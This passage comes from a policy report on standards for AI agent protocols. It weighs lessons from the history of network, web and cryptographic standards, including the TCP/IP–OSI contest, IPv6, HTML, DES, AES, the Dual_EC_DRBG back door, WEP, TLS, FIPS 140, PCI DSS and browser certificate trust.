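Price also mattered, because companies could implement TCP/IP for free but had to buy OSI's standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was the more complete design but that a computing manager would hardly choose it over something free that "you just have to load".

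TCP/IP was free largely because the Defense Department had paid for it. The department hired the engineering firm BBN and several universities, including MIT and Berkeley, to write versions for popular operating systems. *History of Computer Communications* concludes that this support let TCP/IP "leapfrog market forces". In *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, Russell (2014) calls the internet's approach autocratic. On this view, its designers could move quickly because they had only one customer to satisfy.

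Crocker objects that central funding didn't mean central decision-making, because the daily work required agreement among very independent people. The two accounts can both be true, since engineers may have argued freely about the design while ARPA decided when the old protocol would stop working.

Private companies came in later. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) credits start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which built products to connect large organisations' computers. In August 1986, representatives of 65 suppliers attended a workshop on TCP/IP. These companies did much to spread the protocols, but they built on more than a decade of public spending, so the success of TCP/IP was not purely private.

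Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, thinks Russell's article gives too much weight to committees and too little to TCP/IP's head start. A larger network is more useful to join because it reaches more people. This helps explain why OSI couldn't catch up in the late 1980s, but not how TCP/IP got ahead. Most likely, ARPA's money and its 1983 deadline created the lead, free code and new companies extended it, and OSI's delays gave them time to do so. We can't tell from this one contest how much each contributed.

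Both sides had government backing, so that alone can't explain the result. ARPA paid people to write software and run it, while GOSIP required agencies to buy products that barely existed. This is a reason for an agency such as NIST to pay for working implementations of an agent standard before anyone considers requiring it.

Part of OSI is still in use. The CCITT and ISO developed the X.509 certificate format as part of OSI's directory standards, and the IETF later adapted it for the internet. Elena's agent relies on X.509 certificates whenever it opens an encrypted connection to the hotel. A formal body can therefore produce a lasting component even if the larger system fails.

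### IPv6: an open standard that spread slowly

Open membership, free documents and expert engineers were not enough to get IPv6 adopted quickly. The IETF designed it to replace IPv4, the version of IP that the early internet used, because addresses were running out. By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year. At that rate, one widely used class of addresses would have run out in 1994, according to *How We Measure* (Huston, 2025).

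The IETF defined IPv6 in the mid-1990s, but in 2013 the protocol carried only about 1% of internet traffic. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that on 28 March 2026, some thirty years after the standard appeared, Google first recorded more than half of its users connecting over IPv6. The share was 73% in France but only 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt.

Other measurements of IPv6 adoption are lower. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the worldwide figure at 42%, weighting each country by its number of internet users. *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026) points out that IPv6 makes up only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks connect to each other. These figures measure different things, and many people who can use IPv6 still spend much of their time on services that don't use it.

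APNIC attributes the slow uptake of IPv6 mainly to money. Network companies had invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted to get full use out of it. They could also stretch their supply of addresses by letting many devices share one. IPv6 can't communicate directly with IPv4, so a company that added IPv6 usually had to keep running IPv4 as well. Newer companies with less invested in IPv4, such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to start with IPv6.

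China's government has pushed IPv6 adoption much harder than most. The share of Chinese internet users with active IPv6 rose from 49% to 77% over the five-year plan that ended in 2025, according to *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Yet IPv6 carried only 35% of the country's traffic in June 2026. The campaign evidently reached users faster than it moved traffic, much as GOSIP changed what agencies had to buy more than what they used.

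A new agent protocol from the IETF could meet the same resistance. If a hotel's MCP server already takes bookings, and agents using the new protocol can't communicate with it directly, the hotel has to pay for a second system before it sees any benefit.

### HTML: when browser makers left

W3C originally maintained HTML, the language of web pages, but eventually handed that job to a group run by browser makers. After publishing HTML 4.01 in 1999, W3C put most of its effort into XHTML, a stricter language. Browsers that followed XHTML's rules closely would refuse to display a page with even one coding mistake, and the planned second version would not have been compatible with existing pages. In June 2004, Mozilla and Opera asked W3C to extend ordinary HTML instead, so that pages could behave more like programs. W3C declined, and within days people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced their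 own group, WHATWG.

W3C changed its mind and in 2007 based HTML5 on WHATWG's draft. This brought in Microsoft, which had stayed out of WHATWG because the group lacked a patent policy. But W3C wanted a finished edition while WHATWG wanted to keep revising its text, so for several years web developers had two versions of HTML to follow. In 2019 W3C agreed to leave the text to WHATWG.

Browser makers were members of W3C, but they could leave because a change to HTML has no effect until browsers support it. Agent developers have similar power over MCP and A2A. If a standards body chose a design that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disliked, they could continue with their own designs, and most hotels would have to follow.

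Agent projects could copy WHATWG's rule that a new feature normally needs tests and support from at least two browser makers. MCP requires only one working prototype.

### Comparing the dates

The dates below are approximate because "proposal" and "wide use" can mean different things for different standards.

| Standard | Proposal | Publication | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | 1974 | 1980, as a Defense Department standard | By the mid-1990s |
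| OSI | 1977 | 1984, for the seven-layer model | Never as a complete system |
| IPv6 | Early 1990s | Mid-1990s | Half of Google's users in 2026 |
| HTML5 | 2004 | 2014 | Partly before publication |
| MCP | Summer 2024 | November 2024 | By December 2025 |

After MCP's launch, its maintainers released new versions in March, June and November 2025 and in July 2026, an average of one about every five months. An ISO project usually takes three years, so one that began when MCP launched would finish in late 2027. If that project had copied MCP's original design, its standard would include sessions, which MCP has since removed.

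In every version of MCP, a client has been able to list a server's tools and call one. A formal standard for that part alone would have needed fewer changes than one covering the whole protocol. The shortest gap between versions was under three months and the latest was eight months. This could mean that MCP is becoming more stable, but four gaps are too few to establish a trend.

### Does the comparison hold for agents?

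Agent software changes much faster than networks did. Replacing a network in the 1980s often meant buying equipment and changing operating systems, whereas an agent's maker can update millions of copies overnight. AI coding tools can also do much of the work of rewriting connectors. An early mistake in an agent standard is therefore easier to correct than a mistake in TCP/IP would have been, which weakens the case for waiting for a formal body to produce a careful design.

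But fast adoption can bring lock-in sooner. Lock-in occurs when users stay with an inferior standard because moving would cost too much or would work only if others moved too. Suppose a hotel chain takes 400,000 bookings a year from agents, and a new protocol would save it ten cents on each. Adding the protocol costs $20,000. If agents used it for every booking, the chain would save $40,000 a year and recover its costs in six months. If they used it for only 5% of bookings, the chain would save $2,000 a year and need ten years. Hotels might therefore wait for agent makers to adopt the protocol, while agent makers waited for hotels.

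Software that translates between the old protocol and the new one lets a hotel switch without losing its existing customers. Large internet companies such as Cloudflare already do this for websites, accepting both IPv4 and IPv6 connections even if the website's own servers support only one. But the owners of those servers then have less reason to upgrade. Translation between agent protocols might similarly keep everyone connected while leaving an old weakness in place for years.

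A few companies can sometimes end the waiting by moving together, as the browser makers did. ARPA did it alone in 1983, but the network had only a few hundred computers, and their owners depended on ARPA's money. MCP's maintainers can publish a version that breaks old software, but they can't switch off the servers that still use the previous version.

Lock-in is probably strongest in identity and permissions. A developer can replace a message format by changing software on both sides. Replacing a credential may also mean changing contracts, customer accounts, audit records and each company's list of trusted issuers. This is a reason to start formal work on credentials early, even while message formats are still changing.

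Earlier agent standards also show the risk of writing standards with too little practical use. Long before today's language models, researchers designed two languages for messages between software agents, KQML and FIPA-ACL, which labelled each message with a purpose such as "request" or "inform". Du and colleagues note that both remained largely research prototypes. The languages carefully defined what messages meant but had no internet-wide addresses or verifiable identities, so an agent couldn't easily use them with an unfamiliar agent.

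### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Independent implementations would be the best early evidence that a formal standard is usable. Two teams that share no code should each build a product from the published text alone, then try to complete a booking, refuse a payment above a set limit and cancel a task. If they have to ask the authors what a sentence means, the text isn't ready. The ITU could run this test on its requirements for cooperating agents, and the IETF could do so before approving a session protocol that many people have offered to review but far fewer to implement.

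Whether anyone will use the standard is a separate question. Downloads and lists of supporting companies are poor evidence, since GOSIP had the support of a whole government and was still little used. A better measure would be the share of tasks completed between unrelated companies that run on the formal standard, especially among companies that previously used MCP or A2A. If most of those companies moved to it within two or three years without a legal requirement, the critics' prediction would be wrong. If they added the standard to their products but still sent nearly all their traffic through the old protocols, the result would look more like OSI or the early years of IPv6.

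MCP's upgrade will provide evidence about lock-in much sooner. By July 2027, a survey of public servers could show how many still depend on the sessions that the maintainers removed a year earlier. If few do, companies can reasonably adopt an imperfect protocol now and replace it later. If many do, there is a stronger case for settling the basic design before many more hotels connect.

China may provide a test of government mandates. If it makes its agent identity codes compulsory, as SESEC expects, researchers could compare how many agents register with how many transactions check the codes. They could also see whether companies outside China adopt the system when no law requires it.

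## Getting the security right: what encryption, Wi-Fi and web standards show

People who want NIST to lead on agent security point to its cryptographers and to the Advanced Encryption Standard, which much of the world uses, while critics point to a random-number generator with a probable back door that NIST kept in its guidance for eight years. Supporters of the IETF, ISO and the company foundations each claim that their own process would have caught such a flaw. Since the 1970s, some standards have been insecure because their writers made mistakes, and others because someone weakened them on purpose.

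### DES: a strong design with a short key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, asked for an encryption algorithm to protect unclassified government data. IBM supplied the only serious candidate. NBS had few cryptographers, so it asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate the design. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks the encryption on foreign ones, so it had reasons to want a strong standard and reasons to want a weak one.

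The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977. Its 56-bit key allowed about 72 quadrillion (2<sup>56</sup>) possible keys. Critics suspected NSA of shortening the key and of hiding a trapdoor in the S-boxes, the tables that do much of the scrambling. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design.

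The S-boxes were stronger than outsiders could have known. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), a member of IBM's team, revealed that the team knew in 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, which compares how small differences between two messages pass through a cipher. Academic researchers published the method only around 1990. IBM had built the S-boxes to resist it, but kept the reasons secret after talks with NSA because the method would have helped other countries attack ciphers or improve their own. For 17 years, outsiders could not tell whether the secrecy concealed a strength or a trapdoor.

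The short key was a real and visible weakness. NBS recorded that some participants at a government workshop already thought 56 bits too few. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, settled the argument with a machine that cost under $250,000. EFF announced that it tried 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. This was faster than average, because the machine had covered only about a quarter of the keys. A full search would have taken nine and a half days, and the average search half that. At the same speed, the average search for a 64-bit key would have taken over three years (4.7 days × 256).

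Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted expected DES to be adequate for five to ten years, but it remained a federal standard for 28 years. NIST reviewed it about every five years. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) reports that organisations that had already installed DES tended to support keeping it.

### AES and the post-quantum contest

The government's first attempt at a successor failed. In 1993 it proposed SKIPJACK, a secret NSA cipher inside a chip that let officials with a court order recover the key. Five invited experts examined the cipher and found no shortcut for breaking it, but their finding persuaded few people. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found a flaw in the key-recovery protocol, which the experts hadn't been asked to examine closely. Few companies wanted to sell a product that foreign customers would refuse to buy.

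Smid, who led NIST's work on the replacement, says the agency had a small team, no money for outside research and a damaged reputation. In January 1997 it announced an open contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The first workshop dealt only with the requirements, and its participants called for keys of 128 and 256 bits. This ended the old argument about key size, because the government hadn't chosen the sizes.

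NIST received 21 entries, of which 15 were complete. Every team had a reason to break its rivals' ciphers, and by the second conference, in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15. NIST chose five finalists that summer. In October 2000 it picked Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and approved the standard in December 2001.

NSA chose not to enter, because a win would have made the contest look rigged and a loss would have embarrassed the agency. NIST never worked out what to do if NSA reported a weakness but classified the details. It went ahead and hoped this wouldn't happen. The contest also left some doubts about Rijndael's margin of safety. At the last conference, representatives of the other four finalists all named Rijndael as their second choice on the condition that its designers add more rounds of scrambling, but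 NIST kept the original number.

NIST reused the method for a hash function, SHA-3, and then for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. It accepted 69 post-quantum candidates in 2017. Outsiders broke two of them after more than four years of public study. In February 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM used a laptop to recover a key in a weekend for Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST had just advanced to an extra round, in about an hour on a single processor core.

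NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, eight years after asking for comments on the requirements. The late breaks are a good argument for that pace. They also explain why NIST wanted several winners this time, whereas most participants in the AES contest had preferred one. In 2025 it chose another scheme, HQC, as a backup based on different mathematics from its main method for agreeing on keys.

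### Dual_EC_DRBG: two points and a secret number

Encryption needs random numbers for its keys. A computer gathers a little true randomness and stretches it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys, however good the cipher is.

NIST's guidance of June 2006 included four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from NSA, though NIST's document didn't mention this. The generator uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. A computer can add such a point to itself any number of times, so "7P" means P added to itself seven times. Working backwards from 7P and P to the number seven is impractical if the number is large. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state. At each step it does two things:

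1. It calculates *s*Q and releases most of the result as random output.
2. It calculates *s*P and uses part of the result as the next secret state.

Suppose whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. This person can reconstruct *s*Q from the output and multiply it by *d*. Since *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P, the result gives the next state, and with it all later output. For an example with ordinary numbers, let Q be 5, P be 15 and *d* be 3. Someone who sees 35, which is 7 × 5, can multiply it by 3 to get 105, which is 7 × 15, without working out that *s* is 7. Anyone could find *d* here by dividing 15 by 5, but the equivalent division on the curve is impractical, so only someone who chose P and Q together would be likely to know *d*.

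The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) summarise tests in which they and others measured the danger by replacing the constants in real software with ones whose *d* they knew. A 16-processor cluster broke a connection made with one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in under three seconds. Most of the other attacks took an hour or more.

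NIST received several warnings. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q in a way that would have made a secret *d* much less likely, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In spring 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the output wasn't properly random. NIST published the algorithm anyway. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door at a conference. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number, and kept the algorithm.

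Users could in theory generate their own P and Q, but NIST's document advised against it, and only products with the original points could pass the federal conformance tests. The tests therefore pushed companies towards the points that NSA had supplied. They also missed an ordinary bug that made one certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used free library, fail its self-test whenever someone switched Dual_EC_DRBG on.

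A change to the standard's text in March 2007 made the attack easier. Under the first version, software that mixed in extra data at each request often blocked the attack by accident. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* shows how a step added in the revision removed that obstacle. The step was officially meant to protect earlier output if someone stole the generator's internal state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler fix that would have done this without helping an attacker.

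In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that NSA had written the standard and deliberately built in its weakness. Reuters reported in December that NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the algorithm BSAFE's default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened any product. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, later said that NSA had wanted the algorithm for its own equipment and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. His account doesn't explain the payment or the order not to discuss Q. Nobody has published *d*, so the public evidence that NSA holds it is strong but circumstantial.

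NIST told users to stop using Dual EC DRBG in September 2013. In April 2014 it dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance and urged anyone still using it to switch quickly, and NIST (2015) notes that its testing programme stopped accepting it that year. NIST's *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, slides from December 2013, end with an open question about "developing standards in an adversarial world". The agency has since published principles for its cryptographic work, including openness and transparency, but US law still requires it to consult the NSA.

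### What ISO accepted and what it refused

ISO and the IEC did no better with Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved their committee's draft on random numbers, which did not include the algorithm. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that did. In 2005 ISO published a standard with the algorithm in it. Every country had a vote, but few had anyone who would notice where the algorithm's two constants came from. ISO also charged for the text, which Bernstein and colleagues think discouraged outside experts from checking it.

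The same committee was much more careful in 2014, when the United States proposed Simon and Speck, two NSA ciphers for small devices. NSA employees who had helped design the ciphers also edited the draft standard. They did not publish an explanation of the design until 2017, four years after the ciphers appeared, and critics found that the explanation mostly repeated other people's analysis. In the last ballot, 14 countries approved the draft and eight rejected it, so approval fell just short of two-thirds. In April 2018, the working group voted eight to four to cancel the project, with four countries abstaining.

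The committee stressed that this was not a judgment on the ciphers' security. NSA says it knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit either one. A secure cipher can still be a poor choice for a standard if its designers won't give others enough information to evaluate it.

Despite the refusal, in November 2018 ISO published two standards for using the ciphers in radio tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different committee had handled those standards. National voting let opponents stop the ciphers in one committee but not throughout ISO.

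### Wi-Fi: a good cipher used badly

The first Wi-Fi encryption was weak even without sabotage by a spy agency. IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, published it in 1997 as WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy). WEP used RC4, a cipher that was well regarded at the time. The sender combined a shared secret key with a 24-bit starting value, and RC4 turned the two into a long stream of bits, which the sender mixed with the message. The sender transmitted the starting value unencrypted so that the receiver could produce the same stream.

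Two packets encrypted with the same starting value and key use the same stream. An eavesdropper can combine the encrypted packets to cancel out the stream, which leaves the two messages mixed only with each other. If the eavesdropper knows or can guess one message, they can then read the other.

There are 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, starting values, but a repeat can come early because any two packets can match, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of packets. With random starting values, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 1.18 × √(2<sup>24</sup>), or roughly 4,800 packets. A network carrying five megabits a second in full-size packets sends that many in about 12 seconds. Some Wi-Fi cards made repeats even more likely by counting up from zero each time they started.

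Jesse Walker, an Intel engineer, warned in October 2000 that WEP was unsafe with a key of any size. A few months later, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner described several practical attacks in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* and blamed "misapplication of cryptographic primitives". WEP's integrity check, for example, was a checksum designed to catch accidental errors. An attacker who knew where a price appeared in a packet could change €180 to €280 and correct the checksum without knowing the key. Cryptographers would probably have caught both faults in a few weeks, but few had read the standard, which IEEE charged for.

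IEEE began work on a full repair, which would use AES. Many existing Wi-Fi cards couldn't run AES, and their owners needed something sooner. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group that certifies products, took the parts of IEEE's draft that old hardware could run and announced them as WPA in October 2002. WPA still used RC4, but with a new key for each packet and a 48-bit counter. Manufacturers could release it as a software update. IEEE finished the full standard, 802.11i, in June 2004, and the Alliance certified products for it as WPA2.

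This division of labour was sensible because the alliance limited the damage while the standards body replaced the broken part. But the stopgap had its own weaknesses, and many networks kept using it long after better equipment came out. WPA2 also had a serious flaw. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset its counter and caused the stream to repeat, much as in WEP. Years earlier, researchers had published a correct mathematical proof for that part of the protocol, but it didn't cover what happens when a device installs the same key twice.

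### From Netscape's SSL to TLS 1.3

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, designed SSL so that people could safely send card numbers to websites. It never released the first version and shipped the second in 1995. An attacker who could alter messages during SSL 2.0's opening exchange could make both sides settle on the weakest cipher they supported. In September 1995, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, who later helped break WEP, found that Netscape's browser generated its random numbers largely from the time of day, so they could guess a key in under a minute. Netscape redesigned the protocol with outside help and published SSL 3.0 in 1996.

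The IETF then took over and issued a slightly modified version as TLS 1.0 in 1999. Open ownership didn't make the protocol secure right away. For the next 15 years, researchers found attacks, browser makers worked around them, and the IETF changed the standard later. In 2015 two teams showed that attackers could downgrade many connections to 512-bit keys. Software still supported these keys even though the American export rules that led to their use in the 1990s had ended.

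The IETF asked researchers to analyse the drafts of TLS 1.3 before it published the standard. There were 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018. Several academic teams built formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of the protocol and of everything an attacker on the network may do. A computer can search the model for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated goal, or help to prove that none exists. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues found such a sequence in a proposed way for users to prove their identity after connecting. A dishonest website could have used it to pose as one of its visitors at another site. The working group fixed the design before anyone depended on it.

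The group also removed old ciphers and options instead of patching them again. Some banks and other companies objected because they used one of the removed methods to inspect traffic inside their own networks. The IETF declined to restore it, but it could not stop another standards body, ETSI, from publishing a variant of TLS 1.3 with a reusable key that allowed such inspection.

Formal analysis had limits here too. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that, in one uncommon setup, an attacker could send a device's own messages back to it, so that it connected to itself and accepted the connection as one with its partner. The existing proofs didn't cover the case where one device was at both ends of a connection.

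### Who wrote the text, and who attacked it

| Standard | Origin of the design | Outside scrutiny before approval | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | IBM, with advice from NSA | Limited; design reasons secret | Key too short by 1998 |
| SSL 2.0 | Netscape | Very little | Replaced within about two years |
| WEP | IEEE | Very little | Broken by 2001 |
| AES | Two Belgian cryptographers | Two years, by rivals and others | Adopted in Wi-Fi, TLS and many other systems |
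| Dual_EC_DRBG | NSA | Researchers reported faults; NIST kept the design | Dropped in 2014 |
| TLS 1.3 | IETF | Four years, by several academic teams | Wide use; one gap in the proofs found in 2019 |
| First post-quantum standards | Academic and company teams | Nearly seven years, by rivals and others | Adoption under way |

The type of body that sets a standard is a poor guide to how secure the standard will be. The most useful comparison is between AES and Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST published less than five years apart. Kelsey, who edited the guidance on Dual_EC_DRBG, and Ferguson, who exposed its weakness, had earlier worked on the same AES entry. NIST's skills can't have changed much in that time, but its procedure was very different. In the AES competition, a candidate lost to a rival if an attack on it went unanswered. Dual_EC_DRBG had no rival, so its critics had to persuade NIST to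 remove something that NSA wanted.

Publishing a draft is therefore not enough. Outsiders found the faults in Dual_EC_DRBG before and after NIST approved it, and nothing obliged the agency to answer them. The better processes rewarded people for breaking the design and gave the standards body a reason to act on what they found. DES is a partial exception. A closed team produced a design ahead of public knowledge, but this depended on IBM and NSA knowing far more than everyone else.

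Even careful reviewers miss flaws, so how easily users can replace a broken part also matters. TLS lets the two sides choose among ciphers, so websites could stop using RC4 by changing a setting, while owners of early Wi-Fi cards had to wait for WPA or buy new cards. But letting the two sides choose also kept the 512-bit keys available for an attacker to select. A standard therefore needs both a way to add new options and a date on which each old one stops working.

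These few famous cases can't show how often each kind of process succeeds. Later designers could also learn from earlier mistakes.

### Testing agent protocols and credentials

MCP and A2A already meet part of this standard because outsiders can read their proposed changes. But a review like Akamai's happens only by chance, and the prototypes MCP requires show that a feature works without testing whether it resists attack. The Agentic AI Foundation could pay outside teams to attack each release candidate for a fixed period and require the maintainers to respond publicly to every reported flaw before they vote.

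Credentials are the best candidate for formal analysis because their goals are precise. Designers could use a model of the token exchange described earlier to check whether any sequence of requests gives the taxi firm's agent a permission that Elena never granted. They could also check whether ten agents, each within its own $60 limit, can together spend more than her $400. But they have to state these goals first. As with the Wi-Fi proof, the analysis would not detect the overspending if the model left out the running total.

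There is good evidence that this works for login standards. In 2016, four years after the IETF issued OAuth 2.0, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz published a formal analysis of it. Among other flaws, they found that a malicious login service could trick an app into handing over a code issued by a legitimate one. This flaw matters more for agents than for most apps, since an MCP client may connect to a server it has never used before. The OpenID Foundation did better with FAPI 2.0, its stricter rules for OAuth. Researchers in Stuttgart analysed the drafts, and the foundation fixed the flaws they found before approving the final text.

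For chains of delegation, where nobody has deployed a standard, NIST could run a contest without writing a protocol itself. It would first settle the requirements in public, such as how soon a cancellation must reach the last agent in the chain and whether two services should be able to link Elena's visits. The competing teams would then attack each other's designs. Several rival drafts already exist, so the contest would have enough entries. The delay would be acceptable for credentials, but not for message formats.

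Agent protocols also need protection against being forced back to an older version. If an attacker controlled a gateway between Elena's agent and the hotel, they could delete the newest versions from the hotel's Universal Commerce Protocol profile and leave the two sides with older, weaker ones. TLS 1.3 detects this interference because both sides check a protected record of everything they exchanged while choosing a version. A signed profile would help in the same way if the agent refused unsigned or outdated copies.

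The move to post-quantum cryptography is less urgent for most agent tokens than for encrypted messages. An eavesdropper can record a message today and decrypt it in ten years, whereas a forged token for a taxi ride is worthless once the ride is over. The move is more urgent for signed payment mandates and audit logs, because a court may need to rely on them years later. Switching to post-quantum signatures will be much easier if protocols state which signature method they use and let companies change it.

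Dual_EC_DRBG is also a reason to look closely at anything NSA contributes, but the risk depends on the kind of contribution. NSA helped write the October 2026 practices on agent incidents. Advice to restrict an agent's network connections contains no hidden number, and any competent engineer can judge it by reading it. Distrust is more reasonable if an agency supplies constants, a cipher or finished software and won't explain how it made them.

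### Where the comparison with encryption fails

All of this concerns the software around the model. No proof or contest yet covers how the model itself will behave. Cryptographers can state "nobody without the key can read the message" mathematically and then try to prove it, but nobody has stated "the agent does what Elena would want" precisely enough to prove. The attacker's options are also much harder to list, because any sentence in a hotel review might be a prompt injection.

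Like the AES contest, the agent-breaking competitions that NIST has run with Gray Swan are useful for finding faults, but their results don't last as long. AES is the same function today as in 2001, so each failed attack on it is still evidence of its security. An agent's maker may replace the model every few months, and the new model can be vulnerable to attacks that the old one resisted.

For now, proofs are most useful for the limits that ordinary software places on a model. Engineers could prove that a payment program will never spend more than €180 a night, whatever request the model sends. They would need tests to measure how often the model picks a bad hotel within that limit. The test results should state the model's version and the date, and the hotel or the bank should ask for new results when the maker changes the model.

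## How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The hotel or the bank can ask for new test results, but the agent's maker doesn't have to supply them. MCP, the IETF's standards and NIST's guidance on agents are all voluntary. People disagree about whether that is enough and, if it isn't, who should require makers to comply.

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes the opposite view. In a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), it joined Consumer Reports and other groups in calling for mandatory government standards for advanced AI, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech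 companies will allow them to."

Whether a standard should be compulsory depends largely on who bears the loss when a company ignores it. If a hotel gets a message format wrong, it loses bookings and soon fixes the fault, so nobody needs to force it. If an agent's maker lets stolen tokens work for a day, most of the loss falls on other people. The case for making standards compulsory is therefore much stronger for credentials, logs and incident reports than for message formats.

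Large buyers, business partners and companies that control access to a market have all made voluntary standards binding without a law. Lawmakers have also done so, in at least two ways.

### Government purchasing: encryption modules

FIPS 140 is the federal security standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and hold keys. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules that have passed its tests. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module. The laboratory sends a report to a validation programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart. The programme's reviewers ask questions and eventually issue a certificate.

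Unlike GOSIP, this rule changed what companies sell. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 shows 181 modules awaiting certificates, including some from Apple, Google, Samsung and Alibaba. Private customers often get the same tested modules because vendors have little reason to maintain a weaker version for them.

The main weakness has been delay. Waits under the current version, FIPS 140-3, rose from 647 days one October to 728 the following May, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. Lawlor (2025), who works at a testing laboratory, estimated that about 15 people ran the whole programme, which had 236 modules in process and issued seven certificates in August and September 2025.

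The queue has since shrunk. Only 13 modules on the November list were still waiting for review to begin, and nine of those had joined that stage since late October. The other four belong to the memory-chip maker SK hynix. An Amazon module is one example of the change. It waited 329 days before its review began in April 2026, then reached the final stage seven weeks later, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

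The process is still slow, even with a shorter queue. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reports that SafeLogic's module entered the programme on 19 May, and six months later reviewers were still settling their comments on it. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the full cost at over $200,000 and the time at 18 to 30 months, although its figure of almost two years in the queue no longer matches NIST's list. These delays have mattered more since September, when the older FIPS 140-2 certificates expired. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* says that agencies can keep older modules in existing systems, but new federal sales need a current certificate.

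Updates cause a second problem. NIST acknowledges that a security patch can invalidate a module's certificate, which leaves users to choose between the patched version and the validated one. It is working on automated tests to shorten validation. The problem would be worse for agents, because MCP has changed about every five months and could go through three or four versions during an 18-month validation. Purchasing rules would work better for the parts of an agent system that change more slowly, such as the software that stores keys or enforces a spending limit.

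### Contract: payment-card security

In 2006 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded a private council to maintain PCI DSS, the security rules for anyone who handles card data. The card networks enforce the rules through contracts, because the council has no power over merchants. The networks put the rules in their contracts with banks, and the banks put them in their contracts with merchants. If a hotel ignores the rules and loses its guests' card numbers, the network can charge the bank, which can pass the bill on to the hotel or stop processing its payments. Nearly every hotel wants to take cards, so the rules spread around the world without a treaty.

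Large merchants need a yearly assessment, usually by an outside specialist, while small ones mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire. Even companies that pay for assessments often lapse. Verizon, which carries them out, found that only 27.9% of the organisations it studied in 2019 had kept up every requirement between assessments. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from its tills. We don't know how many thefts the rules have prevented, so these failures don't show that the rules are useless.

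The card networks also write the rules, decide who has broken them and collect the penalties. After hackers broke into the shoe retailer Genesco's computer systems in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million, and the banks took the money from Genesco. Genesco denied breaking the rules, but it had no contract with Visa, so it had to take over its banks' claims before it could sue.

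### Gatekeepers: browsers and certificates

A browser accepts a website's certificate only if the browser's maker trusts the authority that issued it. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla can therefore put an authority out of business by withdrawing that trust.

In 2011, browser makers removed DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt within a month. Intruders had issued more than 500 false certificates in its name, and someone had used one to spy on the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar had known of the break-in for weeks without telling the browser makers.

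Symantec was too large to cut off overnight. Google accused it of years of poor supervision and withdrew Chrome's trust in stages that ended in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor. In 2024 Google acted against Entrust for repeatedly breaking the rules, though nobody had broken into Entrust's systems. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates that November but kept trusting existing ones, so websites had time to switch.

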